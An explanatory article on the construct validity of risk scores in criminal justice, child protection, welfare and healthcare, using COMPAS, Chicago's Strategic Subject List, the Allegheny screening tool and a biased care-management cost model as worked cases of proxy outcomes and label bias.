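# Construct Validity of Automated Risk Scores in Criminal Justice, Public Services, Healthcare and Insurance

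## Risk scores and what it means for one to be valid

A risk score is a number or category that an organisation gives a person to express how likely a stated future event is, or how much the person will cost. The event may be an arrest, the removal of a child from home, a finding of benefit fraud or a hospital stay. Courts, police forces, welfare agencies, hospitals and insurers use these scores to decide whom to detain, whom to investigate, whom to treat first and what to charge. Construct validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what it is meant to measure, for a particular use. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for personality and aptitude tests, and computer scientists took it up much later.

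### How a score is made

Suppose a town's health service can afford handrails for a few hundred homes and wants to fit them where older residents are most likely to fall. Its analysts start with records of the age, medicines, diagnoses and housing of every resident over 70 on some earlier date. They also need a recorded outcome to predict. Nobody writes down every fall, but the ambulance service logs its call-outs, so the analysts choose "an ambulance came for a fall within twelve months".

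Next they fit a model, which means finding the weights on the inputs that best reproduce who had a call-out and who did not. The result may be an equation, a large machine-learning model, or a points table that a nurse can add up on paper (two points for a sedative, three for an old fracture). They then use the model to calculate a number for each of today's residents. Someone picks a cut-off, such as the top tenth, and the service sends a fitter to everyone above it.

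People made a choice at each of these steps. The choice of outcome matters most, because the fitting step reproduces whatever was recorded as the outcome, including any errors.

### Scores in use

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is the score that US courts and researchers have argued over most. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), from its maker Northpointe, dates the tool to 1998. COMPAS has two main risk scales, one for any new offence and one for violent offences. A longer set of "needs" scales, covering problems such as drug use and unstable housing, guides treatment. The inputs come from official records and an interview. For the general risk scale, they cover criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of delinquency. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) quotes the definition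 of recidivism behind the score as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years."

A regression model turns the answers into a raw score, and the software converts that into a decile, a rank from 1 to 10 against a comparison group of other offenders. Deciles of 1 to 4 typically count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. A man with a 4 ranks as less risky than 60% of the group and more risky than 30% of it. The decile is not a probability, and Northpointe warns that if the comparison group is very violent, a low decile need not mean a low risk of violence. Each agency chooses its comparison group, so the same answers can give different deciles at different agencies.

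Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections staff with placement and supervision, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court noted in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*. The court had to decide whether a judge could consider the COMPAS report attached to Loomis's presentence file. According to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016), it allowed judges to weigh the score but not to use it to determine how severe a sentence is. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections says in its public description, *COMPAS*, that the tool informs decisions from arrest to final discharge. The department was still using it at prison intake in fiscal year 2025.

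Police lists rank people by their estimated chance of being involved in serious violence. Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which police stopped using in 2019, scored people by their chance of being involved in a shooting, as victim or shooter.

Child-protection scores help hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used in the Pennsylvania county around Pittsburgh, estimates the chance that the authorities will later remove the child from home. Welfare-fraud scores flag benefit claimants for further review, usually because they resemble past claimants whose files investigators found problems in.

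Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays private plans more for members it expects to cost more. Its payment score predicts spending on a member's care from age, sex and the diagnoses doctors recorded the year before.

Insurance pricing scores estimate what a customer will claim from details such as age, driving record and address, and the insurer sets the premium accordingly. Northpointe tells COMPAS users that its risk scores use the same actuarial science as car insurance premiums. The statistical methods are comparable, but an insurer's score predicts the outcome the insurer cares about, whereas a judge who reads a prediction of arrest presumably cares about crime.

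### Construct, proxy outcome and the kinds of evidence

A construct is the thing that a score is supposed to measure and that nobody can observe directly. In the town, it is proneness to fall. The model instead predicts a proxy outcome, a recorded event that stands in for the construct, which here is an ambulance call-out. Some falls go unrecorded by chance, which makes the score less precise but does not bias it. Others go unrecorded because residents without an alarm pendant get up by themselves or wait for a neighbour, while those with one use it to call an ambulance. A systematic gap between the proxy outcome and the outcome that matters is called label bias, and more data of the same kind will not remove it.

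Evaluators look for several kinds of evidence that a score measures its construct, and they check separately that it is stable.

| Term | What an evaluator asks | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Do the inputs and the outcome cover the construct, and leave out what does not belong to it? | Balance, eyesight and sedatives belong; distance to the ambulance station does not |
| Convergent validity | Does the score agree with other sound measures of the same construct? | High scorers also do badly when a physiotherapist tests their balance |
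| Discriminant validity | Does the score mainly measure something else? | Scores do not simply follow who owns a pendant |
| Predictive validity | How well does the score forecast a later recorded outcome? | High scorers have more call-outs the next year |
| Reliability | Does the same person get the same score when nothing relevant has changed? | A resident gets the same score on Monday and on Friday |

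Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look. Agreement with another measure is weak evidence of validity if both share a fault, and Jacobs and Wallach expect COMPAS to agree with other tools that also treat arrests as crimes. They also set a stricter standard for predictive validity, requiring that the score predict something related to the construct but not used in the model. In the town, that might be hip fractures recorded in hospital files.

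The Allegheny tool has evidence of this stricter kind. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Vaithianathan and colleagues, who found that the tool's removal score also identified children at higher risk of later emergency visits or hospital stays for injury. This is stronger evidence than accurate prediction of removals because, unlike injuries, removals result partly from the child-protection agency's own decisions.

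Discriminant evidence is harder to find because most of a person's characteristics are correlated. One source is the mover study, which compares people's scores just before and just after they move to another region.

Reliability failures can be mundane. Jacobs and Wallach retell a finding by Human Rights Watch about Universal Credit, a British benefit that adjusts to monthly income. The system counted wages over a one-month window that began when the person applied. Someone paid a monthly salary of £1,000 on 30 March and 29 April could have both payments fall into one window and so appear to earn £2,000 a month. A different application date would have changed the income the system calculated for the same worker.

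### From psychological tests to algorithms

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Its main innovation was the term construct validity, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955) then explained at length in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They imagine a test whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. If the tester claims only to predict sweating, that figure and a description of the study are enough. If the tester claims to measure proneness to anxiety, there are other possible explanations to rule out, such as that the test measures academic ambition. The tester then has to show that scores rise with other signs of anxiety, such as acquaintances' ratings of tenseness, but not with social class or career aims.

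Cronbach and Meehl quote the psychologist Anne Anastasi, who disagreed. She held that only a specifically defined criterion can validate a test and that any claim beyond it is "pure speculation." They answered that the criterion may be no better than the test. A psychiatrist's rating of "rigidity" is also a fallible sample of the trait, and may depend on whether the patient straightened a desk blotter. They also cited the thermometer, which people first trusted because it agreed with what felt hot to the touch, and which later replaced touch as the standard. The same argument applies to COMPAS, where the criterion is an arrest record instead of a psychiatrist's rating.

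Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, added that a test can also fail by correlating too highly with tests of something else. They proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and putting all the correlations in one table. A measure should agree more with a different measure of the same trait than with measures of other traits. They rearranged old data on a test of "social intelligence" into such a table. Three parts of the test correlated with one another at only .23 to .31, while each correlated at .31 to .48 with the part of a general mental-alertness test that used a similar format. The data showed no sign of a separate social intelligence. Campbell and Fiske also placed reliability and validity on one scale, defining reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between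 very different ones. On that view, agreement between two risk scores trained on arrest records is evidence of something close to reliability.

By the 1990s there were many kinds of validity, and Messick combined them into one in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He argued that validity is a property of how people interpret scores and act on those interpretations, not of the test itself. A score can be too narrow, missing part of the construct, or too broad, including something irrelevant. The town's score is both, because it misses falls that involve no ambulance and is affected by pendants.

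Messick also counted social consequences as evidence about validity, though some specialists objected that this overloaded the concept. He held that harm counts against validity only when it stems from one of those two faults, and that harm from an accurate description is a matter for social policy.

Jacobs and Wallach brought this tradition to computer science, where models are usually tested on how well they predict new cases. They treat a risk score as a measurement model, a set of assumptions that link something unobservable to data, and ask for each assumption to be stated and tested. Besides the kinds of validity in the table, they list face validity (whether the scores look plausible), hypothesis validity (whether the scores agree with what people already have good reason to believe about the construct) and consequential validity. They go further than Messick on consequences, arguing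 that people should not use a measurement in a setting where it would compromise values they wish to uphold. Messick's narrower rule seems more useful for diagnosing problems, because it separates a bad measure, which needs a new outcome or new inputs, from a good measure used harmfully, which needs a different policy.

Coston and colleagues ask whether anyone should build the score in the first place. Their taxonomy has three parts: validity, reliability over time and across settings, and value-alignment, which covers fairness, privacy and transparency. They put validity before fairness, on the ground that it is hard to judge whether a prediction treats people fairly without knowing what it predicts. They sort the threats to validity by where the mismatch lies:

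- in the attributes, when an input has no plausible link to the outcome, as with attempts to predict criminality from photographs of faces;
- in the target, when the proxy outcome departs from what the designers wanted to know;
- in the population, when the people in the training data differ from the people who will get scores. A lender, for instance, sees defaults only among applicants to whom it lent.

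They suggest identifying the second mismatch by considering what one would ask an oracle. A child-protection worker would ask whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The files record only whether someone called the hotline again or whether the agency removed the child.

### Accurate, stable, equal across groups and invalid

AUC and calibration are two very common measures of accuracy. AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration means that stated risks match how often the outcome occurs. For example, about 20% of people with a stated risk of 20% go on to have the outcome. Neither measures how much a flag should change the estimate of one person's risk. Evaluators use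 positive predictive value and likelihood ratios for that.

Suppose the town has 1,000 older men and 1,000 older women, and 200 of each wear a pendant. Everyone is equally likely to fall, and 30% do in a given year. An ambulance comes for 90% of the wearers who fall and 10% of the others who fall. The model uses pendant-wearing as a predictor and gives wearers a risk of 27% and everyone else 3%.

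Both figures exactly match the call-out rates, so the score is perfectly calibrated for call-outs. Its AUC is about 0.77, above the .65 to .74 that Northpointe reports for COMPAS. Error rates are identical for men and women, and a resident's score stays the same as long as they keep the pendant. Checking the score on fresh data wouldn't reveal a problem either, because that data would also record call-outs rather than falls. But wearers make up a fifth of the people who fall and a fifth of the people who don't, so the AUC for falling is 0.5, no better than chance. The service would be fitting handrails for people who own an alarm, though they are no more likely to fall than anyone else. The ambulance service could still use the same score to plan its crews, because it needs to predict call-outs, which illustrates Messick's point about meaning and use.

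The best-known dispute over COMPAS was about fairness. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with new charges over two years, the benchmark that the tool's creators used. It found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones, and wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often than Black ones. Northpointe replied that a high score meant the same probability of recidivism in both groups. These claims can both be true. As Jacobs and Wallach recount, later papers proved that no such score can equalise both the error rates and the probability of recidivism given a high score when the groups' recorded rates differ. They read the dispute as one about values. It was also about errors in predicting recorded events, which are a proxy for offending, so settling it either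 way would not have shown how well the score tracks offending itself.

Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* holds that construct validity is relevant only to the needs scales, and it justifies the risk scales by their predictive validity. Evidence from New York supports that justification. The state's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) followed 16,303 probation cases from 2009 outside New York City and found that the rearrest rate rose with each decile of the risk score. If Northpointe claims only to predict arrest, its position is coherent and matches Anastasi's. But the guide also says that the tool assesses "risk of recidivism" and helps make people less likely to reoffend. The New York results are only initial evidence for that broader claim because, as Coston and colleagues point out, a model can predict rearrest accurately and crime quite inaccurately.

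## Stating what the score is supposed to measure

Before testing a score such as COMPAS, an evaluator has to settle whether the claim is about arrest or reoffending. One way to do this is to write the claim as a single sentence that names the event, the people scored, the period, the comparison and the decision. For the town's handrail score, it might read: "Among residents over 70, the top-scoring tenth are more likely than the rest to fall in the next twelve months, by enough to justify fitting handrails in their homes first."

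A risk score's figures are easy to misread without a statement of what the score is supposed to measure. In March 2013, Chicago police put 426 people on the first version of their Strategic Subject List. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, followed them for a year. Three of the 426, or 0.7%, died by homicide, while 6.8% were victims of a shooting or were arrested for one.

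The choice of comparison group makes an even larger difference. That 0.7%, which represents three deaths, is about twice the homicide rate among unlisted people who had an arrest linking them to a homicide victim. It is about 24 times the rate among people with an arrest record but no such link, and 233 times the rate among residents with no criminal record.

### How Chicago's list changed

The Illinois Institute of Technology (IIT) built six versions of the model for the Chicago police, starting in 2012. The police received $3.8 million in federal grants for the work, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020).

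Version 1 estimated a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim, not of committing homicide. It had two inputs. The first was the number of homicide victims whom police had earlier arrested with the subject. The second was the number of victims one step further away, who had been arrested with someone arrested with the subject. Recent links counted for more, and the estimated risk rose faster with each additional link. For some people with many links, the estimate was thousands of times the general public's risk, which Saunders and colleagues attribute more to the shape of the fitted curve than to real danger. IIT capped the score at "500+".

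Later versions predicted whether a person would become a "party to violence" within 18 months, meaning a victim or an arrestee in a shooting or homicide. IIT had found that people's own recent records mattered more than their links to victims. Version 5 therefore used eight inputs, listed on the City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List* page: times shot, other serious assaults against the person, age at latest arrest, arrests for violence, arrests for weapons, arrests for drugs, gang affiliation, and the recent trend in criminal activity. Version 6, renamed the Crime and Victimization Risk Model, dropped drug arrests and gang affiliation and sorted people into five tiers. The Chicago Police Department estimated the risk in the top tier at 27 to 35%.

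The score combined the risk of being shot with the risk of shooting someone, seemingly for practical reasons. Victims and shooters overlap heavily, and the use that police described most often was a home visit, known as a custom notification. Officers, community members and service providers told the person that he was at very high risk of being shot, or of shooting someone and spending his life in prison. That message covered both possibilities, so the visitors didn't need to know which was more likely.

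But the data contained far more victims than arrestees, because police hear about most people who get shot and arrest few of those who shoot them. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) reports that fewer than 10% of Chicago's non-fatal shootings and under half of its homicides led to an arrest in the first half of the 2010s. A model trained to predict "victim or arrestee" therefore learns mostly to predict who gets shot. In *Person-Based Predictive Policing*, a set of slides for a 2024 workshop, Hollywood called the last version "largely, a de facto victim prediction system."

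Outside analyses of the version 5 data found similar results. A New York Times reconstruction, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, found that having been a crime victim affected the score far more than arrests did. Age had the largest effect, with scores falling by about 40 points per decade. *How Strategic Is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List*, by Upturn, a non-profit that studies technology and justice, estimated that age accounted for roughly 89% of the variation in scores. Upturn also counted 287,404 people, or 72% of everyone with a score, above 250, the level at which the police said people came to their attention.

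### What officers did with the scores

The model had picked out the 426 people as likely to be killed, but during the pilot police treated them as "persons of interest". District commanders received no specific guidance on what to do about them. Saunders and colleagues interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts. In seven, officers went looking for listed people at home or elsewhere. In ten, officers made contact if they happened to notice listed people, especially if they were acting suspiciously. Officers in the other five did some of both. The researchers also watched 48 presentations at police management meetings, and more than two-thirds did not mention the list. When senior officers did give advice, it included finding ways to detain listed people for longer.

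The score gained more uses in later years. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that commanders could treat it as one of ten criteria for a programme that sought tougher prosecution of repeat offenders. From March 2015 officers wrote scores into arrest reports. The sheriff's office had access to the scores, and prosecutors sometimes received them. Someone who had received a custom notification, a visit that offered help, could face harsher charges at the next arrest. The police department's web page on version 6 stated that the model played no part in any enforcement decision, but the inspector general found that directives for enforcement programmes referred to the list.

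Officers also misunderstood whom the list covered. One district commander estimated that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but in the department's data, 16.3% were confirmed gang members.

The population and the period were wrong for the protective use as well. Everyone arrested in the previous four years got a score, including people arrested for a non-violent misdemeanour, while someone who had been shot but never arrested got none. The forecasts covered 18 months, but the police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so for most of 2018 officers were looking at expired forecasts.

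### The evaluation of the 2013 pilot

Putting people on the list at random would have given the cleanest test, but police were unwilling to do it, so Saunders and colleagues looked for similar people who had stayed off the list. Such people existed partly because each district was meant to list its 20 highest scorers, so a quiet district listed people whose scores would have been too low to qualify in a violent one. A central police unit also used its own judgement about whom to include.

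The researchers started with 17,754 unlisted people who had at least one arrest link to a homicide victim. They weighted this group until it closely resembled the listed people in age, race, arrests, earlier police contact and past victimisation. The weighted group carried as much information as a sample of 273. The two groups still differed somewhat in their scores and second-degree links, so they adjusted for those separately. Differences that police records do not capture could still have affected the results.

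Being on the list did not detectably change a person's chance of being shot or killed. Listed people were about 50% more likely to have at least one "contact card", the form on which officers record an encounter. They were also 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. That estimate is statistically significant but is based on only nine arrests among listed people and five in the matched group. Murder arrests and arrests overall did not differ significantly between the groups.

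Citywide, homicides fell by 3.9 a month from April 2013, just after the list came out. The researchers then repeated the calculation as if the list had come out earlier. They found similar or larger falls for every start month from October 2012 to March 2013, so the decline had begun before the list existed.

Additional contact with police did not statistically explain why listing someone would lead to a shooting arrest. The police department suggested that officers looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting. It is also possible that police attention provoked more violence. Saunders and colleagues thought this unlikely but could not rule it out, partly because the date of the shooting was missing for four of the nine arrests.

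If the department's explanation is right, the accuracy of the later versions is harder to check, because they counted a shooting arrest as a correct prediction. A high score would make an arrest more likely, and the arrest would then count as evidence that the score was accurate. The pilot also suggests that the list was a poor source of suspects. Even with officers consulting it, police arrested only about 2% of the people on it for a shooting that year.

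### The police reply and the end of the programme

The Chicago Police Department responded within days in *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016). It pointed out that the study had tested what police did with the list, not whether the model was accurate, as Saunders and colleagues say themselves. It added that the study covered only the first months of a programme that had since changed a great deal. The department said that version 5 was "more than 3 times as accurate" as version 1, and that no version had used race, gender or neighbourhood.

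The first point is correct, and it limits what anyone can conclude from the pilot, because a good model with no plan for using it could have produced the same results. The accuracy claim is harder to assess because the department didn't say what it had measured. Saunders and colleagues report IIT's figure that 29% of the top 400 people in a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. The closest figure for the pilot is 6.8% within 12 months, so the later version looks like a real improvement even allowing for the longer period. But the 29% is the developer's own figure, and the inspector general found that neither the police nor RAND, the research organisation where Saunders and colleagues worked, had evaluated versions 2 to 5.

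The main objection would have remained even if the score had been more accurate, because an officer who knows that someone has a 29% chance of being shot or arrested for a shooting still doesn't know which to expect. IIT and the police tried to help by displaying each person's risk factors next to the name, so that officers could choose a suitable response.

Others defended scoring people in general. At a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe described a test in Philadelphia in which an algorithm identified people at high risk of causing serious harm considerably better than gun-violence officers and police analysts did. Scott Mourtgos of the Salt Lake City police asked whether it was really preferable for officers to make such predictions in their heads, where nobody can inspect them. This is a fair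 challenge to critics who compare a score with perfection, but it supports scoring people's risk of offending, and Chicago's score was mostly for their risk of being shot.

Critics in Chicago objected to both the list's secrecy and its use. In the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Armed with data, Chicago police try to predict who may shoot*, Karen Sheley of the American Civil Liberties Union complained that people had no way to challenge their place on the list. Andrew Papachristos, the sociologist whose research on arrest networks inspired version 1, also distanced himself from it. The Cato Institute's *More Data, More Problems* reports him saying that his work identified potential victims and did not predict who would shoot someone.

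The police withdrew the programme on 1 November 2019, a month after the federal grant ended. When they told the inspector general that August that they planned to withdraw it, they had still not received a copy of the model from IIT. According to Hollywood, the department never validated the models in operation, and it asked RAND to study its real-time crime centres instead.

### A model that predicts only being shot

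Heller and colleagues used the same police department's records to make a narrower claim. They used 12.7 million records of arrests and victimisations from 1999 to 2019 to build a machine-learning model that predicts who will be shot in the next 18 months. The model scored only people with at least one arrest or two reported victimisations in the previous 50 months. They trained it on earlier periods and tested it on 327,181 people over the 18 months from April 2018.

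| Part of the claim | Chicago police, versions 5 and 6 | Heller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Being a victim of, or arrested for, a shooting or homicide | Being shot, fatally or not |
| People scored | Anyone arrested in the past four years | People with one arrest or two reported victimisations in the past 50 months |
| Period | 18 months, though scores stayed in use for longer | 18 months |
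| Comparison | Other people with an arrest | Others with recent police contact, and all Chicagoans |
| Decision | Home visits, but also prosecution and policing | Offers of social services |

Of the 500 people the model ranked highest, 83 (16.6%) were shot. That is 19 times the rate among everyone with a score and 106 times the citywide rate. The rate was 11.5% among the top 4,244, a cut-off that matches the number of people shot in Chicago during the test period.

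Still, the 500 people ranked highest by the model included only 2% of shooting victims. A third of all victims had too little police contact to get a score, and many of the rest had low scores. The results therefore support a claim about the people at the top of the ranking, but not a claim that the model can find most people who will be shot.

Heller and colleagues deliberately chose to predict gunshot injuries rather than arrests for shootings. Police decide whom to investigate and arrest, and those decisions may be biased. There is no complete record of who fired, so nobody can work out how wrong a model that predicts those arrests is, or for whom. Gunshot injuries are much better recorded. Illinois requires health-care providers to report them to the police, and in surveys of jail inmates who had been shot, almost all said they had sought medical care. Some victims avoid hospitals, but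 Heller and colleagues found little sign of under-reporting in Chicago.

This choice makes the results by race informative. The model gave Black people an average risk 2.2 times as high as other groups'. The predicted rates matched the rates at which Black people were shot, at both low and high scores, which is evidence against heavier policing as the explanation. The model most clearly overestimated risk for Hispanic people near the top of the ranking. Leaving race out of the inputs barely changed the results.

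Heller and colleagues do not call the model fair on this basis. If police make more arrests in some Black neighbourhoods than in others, the model could rank individual Black residents in the wrong order even if its predictions for them were accurate on average. It also produced a score for 78% of the Black men who were shot but for half or fewer of the victims in other groups. A programme that served only the 4,244 people with the highest scores would reach almost no women.

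Heller and colleagues argue that police should not use the same ranking to look for suspects. Their results give no basis for treating the risk of being shot as the risk of shooting someone, and they cannot check how closely the two match without a record of true offending. Mistakes would also have different consequences. Of the top 500 people, 417 were not shot during the test period. Offering those people a place in a social programme would waste money but probably do them little harm, whereas stopping or searching them would take away some of their liberty. Under American law, a prediction alone may not amount to the "reasonable suspicion" that a stop requires. In the journal version, Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2024) write that these barriers "should prevent" the use of such predictions to target law enforcement.

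The case for offering services is also incomplete, because a high risk of being shot does not show that a service would lower that risk. Heller and colleagues calculate that a programme that halved the risk for the 500 people ranked highest would be worth up to $190,900 per person, but the model can't be used to work out which programme would do that.

In READI Chicago, an experimental programme that used a closely related model to find men at high risk, the score seems to have been most useful in combination with human judgement. Community organisations invited the men to take part voluntarily, and nobody passed information about them to the police. Outreach workers also referred men they knew. The programme worked better for these referrals than for the model's, but the fall in serious violence among the outreach workers' referrals came from the men whom the model also rated as high risk.

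### How common police lists of individuals are now

Lists like Chicago's now appear to be rare in the United States. Hollywood described their operational presence as "near zero", although he based this on known programmes and a web search, not a survey of police departments. The National Academies proceedings discuss three prominent cases, all of which have ended: Chicago's list, a points list of "chronic offenders" in Los Angeles, and a list of about 1,000 "prolific offenders" in Pasco County, Florida. In 2024 the Pasco sheriff's office settled a lawsuit over repeated visits to people on its list. According to the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, the office paid four residents $105,000, acknowledged that it had violated residents' constitutional rights and agreed never to run a similar programme.

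Mourtgos noted at the workshop that nearly 70% of American police departments have fewer than 25 officers, and few of those could run such a system. Hollywood speculated that the public dislikes seeing people punished for things they have not done, and that the forecasts are too weak and general to guide officers' actions. He thought risk scores for bail and parole meet less opposition because courts can present them as a reason to supervise or punish people less.

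Since February 2025, the European Union has banned systems that profile individuals to predict whether they will offend. In England, however, Avon and Somerset Police have used models that score individual offenders.

Police may still be scoring people even though separate lists have declined. The R Street Institute reports that prediction has moved into broader products that combine data from many sources, which companies sell as "data fusion" or "real-time intelligence". Some of these products mix inferences about places and people, which makes it harder for outsiders to find out what event the software predicts or whether it scores anyone.

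## Checking the outcome the score was trained to predict

Heller and colleagues could check their predictions because nearly everyone who is shot appears in a medical or police record. Few other outcomes are recorded so completely. So once the claim is written down, an evaluator compares the event it names with the event the model was trained to predict, and asks what besides the construct affects whether that event is recorded.

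In the town, a fall leads to a call-out only if someone has a phone or pendant to call for help. The evaluator lists such extra conditions and asks whether some people are more likely to meet them than others.

Many proxy outcomes are records of resources that people used, such as a hospital bill or an ambulance journey. They reflect need, but also how easily each person can get the service, so people with poor access tend to get low scores. Other proxy outcomes are records of an organisation's own decisions. For example, arrests stand in for offending in COMPAS, and investigators' findings stand in for fraud in the score that the Dutch city of Rotterdam used for welfare claimants. A model trained on such records learns what the organisation tends to do, including its mistakes. It can predict the records accurately even where the organisation is wrong, and if the same organisation acts on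 the score, its actions can help make the prediction come true.

Some records belong to both groups. For example, a hospital admission uses a bed and is also a doctor's decision. It matters who makes the decision and whether that person's organisation will also use the score.

### Spending as a stand-in for medical need

American hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so organisations use commercial scores to decide who gets one. The industry estimates that it applies such scores to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used scores, with data from a large academic hospital on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital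 automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The score's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs. The model used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, but it did not use race. It predicted each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

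Obermeyer and colleagues also had the hospital's medical records, so they could measure illness without relying on spending. They counted each patient's active chronic conditions and looked at test results that show how severe a disease is, such as blood pressure and long-term blood sugar. Then they compared Black and white patients with the same score on these measures.

At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse-controlled diabetes, higher blood pressure, and more severe kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with equal scores. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate from earlier clinical research that the difference in blood sugar alone corresponds to a 30% difference in mortality.

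Checking the score against spending would not have revealed the racial bias, because the score predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, they cost $35,541 and $34,059, respectively.

The problem was that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care, but more emergency care and dialysis. Lack of insurance cannot explain the difference, because everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work and child care keep poorer patients from using care they are entitled to, and that distrust of doctors and bias among doctors also play a part. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor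 took up more of the preventive care they were offered than those assigned to a white doctor.

The count of chronic conditions is also imperfect, because doctors can diagnose only the patients they see. Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year, against 4.9). This probably left some of their illnesses undiagnosed, in which case the real gap in illness at equal scores was wider than the measured one.

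Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to express the bias as places on the programme. They kept replacing white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the group above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase shows how large the bias was, but a better model might not achieve it, because the simulation used illness recorded during the year being predicted, which nobody knows when the score is calculated.

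A more practical test was to change only the outcome the models predicted. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of their data, again without race, and tested them on the remaining third. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Outcome the model predicted | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
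|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on chronic conditions was worse at identifying expensive patients than the model trained on total spending. But it identified almost as much avoidable spending, and its top group had nearly twice the share of Black patients. All three models performed reasonably well on the usual measures of accuracy, so the manufacturer could not have used those measures to decide which outcome to predict.

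Doctors' judgement did little to correct the score. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, while picking those among them with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

Total spending is a poor measure even of the money a care management programme could save, because these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. The manufacturer's choice seemed reasonable because care management is partly meant to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used products of this kind, it judged them by how well they predicted costs. Total spending would be a good outcome to predict for a hospital that wanted to forecast its budget.

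None of the three outcomes measures how much a patient would gain from the programme. Hospitals assume that patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, which may be false for someone whose illness is too advanced for extra appointments to help.

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new outcome that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

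When the study came out in October 2019, the change had only been tested. The researchers and the company planned to include a health-based outcome in a later version, and the researchers hoped other manufacturers would do the same. A hospital that buys such a score today can't assume from the 2019 test that its product has changed. It needs to ask the vendor which outcome the model predicts, and it can use its own records to repeat the comparison of illness at equal scores.

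### Removal from home as a stand-in for harm

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the score for hotline reports about children, has a harder problem, because there is no equivalent of a blood test for neglect. (State law already requires an investigation when the report alleges abuse or severe neglect, so staff have a choice only about the other reports.)

Version 1, used from August 2016 to November 2018, combined two models. One predicted whether the child would be removed from home within two years if the county investigated. The other predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. Each model produced a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw the highest score from either model for any child in the report.

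Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, explain why Version 2 dropped the second outcome, re-referral. Parents in a custody dispute may call the hotline about each other repeatedly, so a high score could reflect a bitter separation. Black children were also most over-represented at the reporting stage. Hotline staff thought many cases with high re-referral scores didn't need investigating. When the developers compared both scores with hospital injuries, the re-referral scores added nothing to the removal scores. Later versions have also predicted only removal, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024).

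Repeat reports were common as well as ambiguous. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), within two years, 49% of children reported between 2010 and 2014 were reported again and 9% were removed from home.

Removal from the home is rarer and presumably closer to serious harm. But it is an official decision, and the developers acknowledge a valid concern that their model might predict the "system response" instead of the danger to the child. In the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the county replied that a judge decides on removal after hearing from lawyers for the parents, the child and the county. The county therefore considers the outcome "reasonably independent" of the agency. It said the difficulty is finding outcomes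 "truly independent of the system and not too rare to be predicted."

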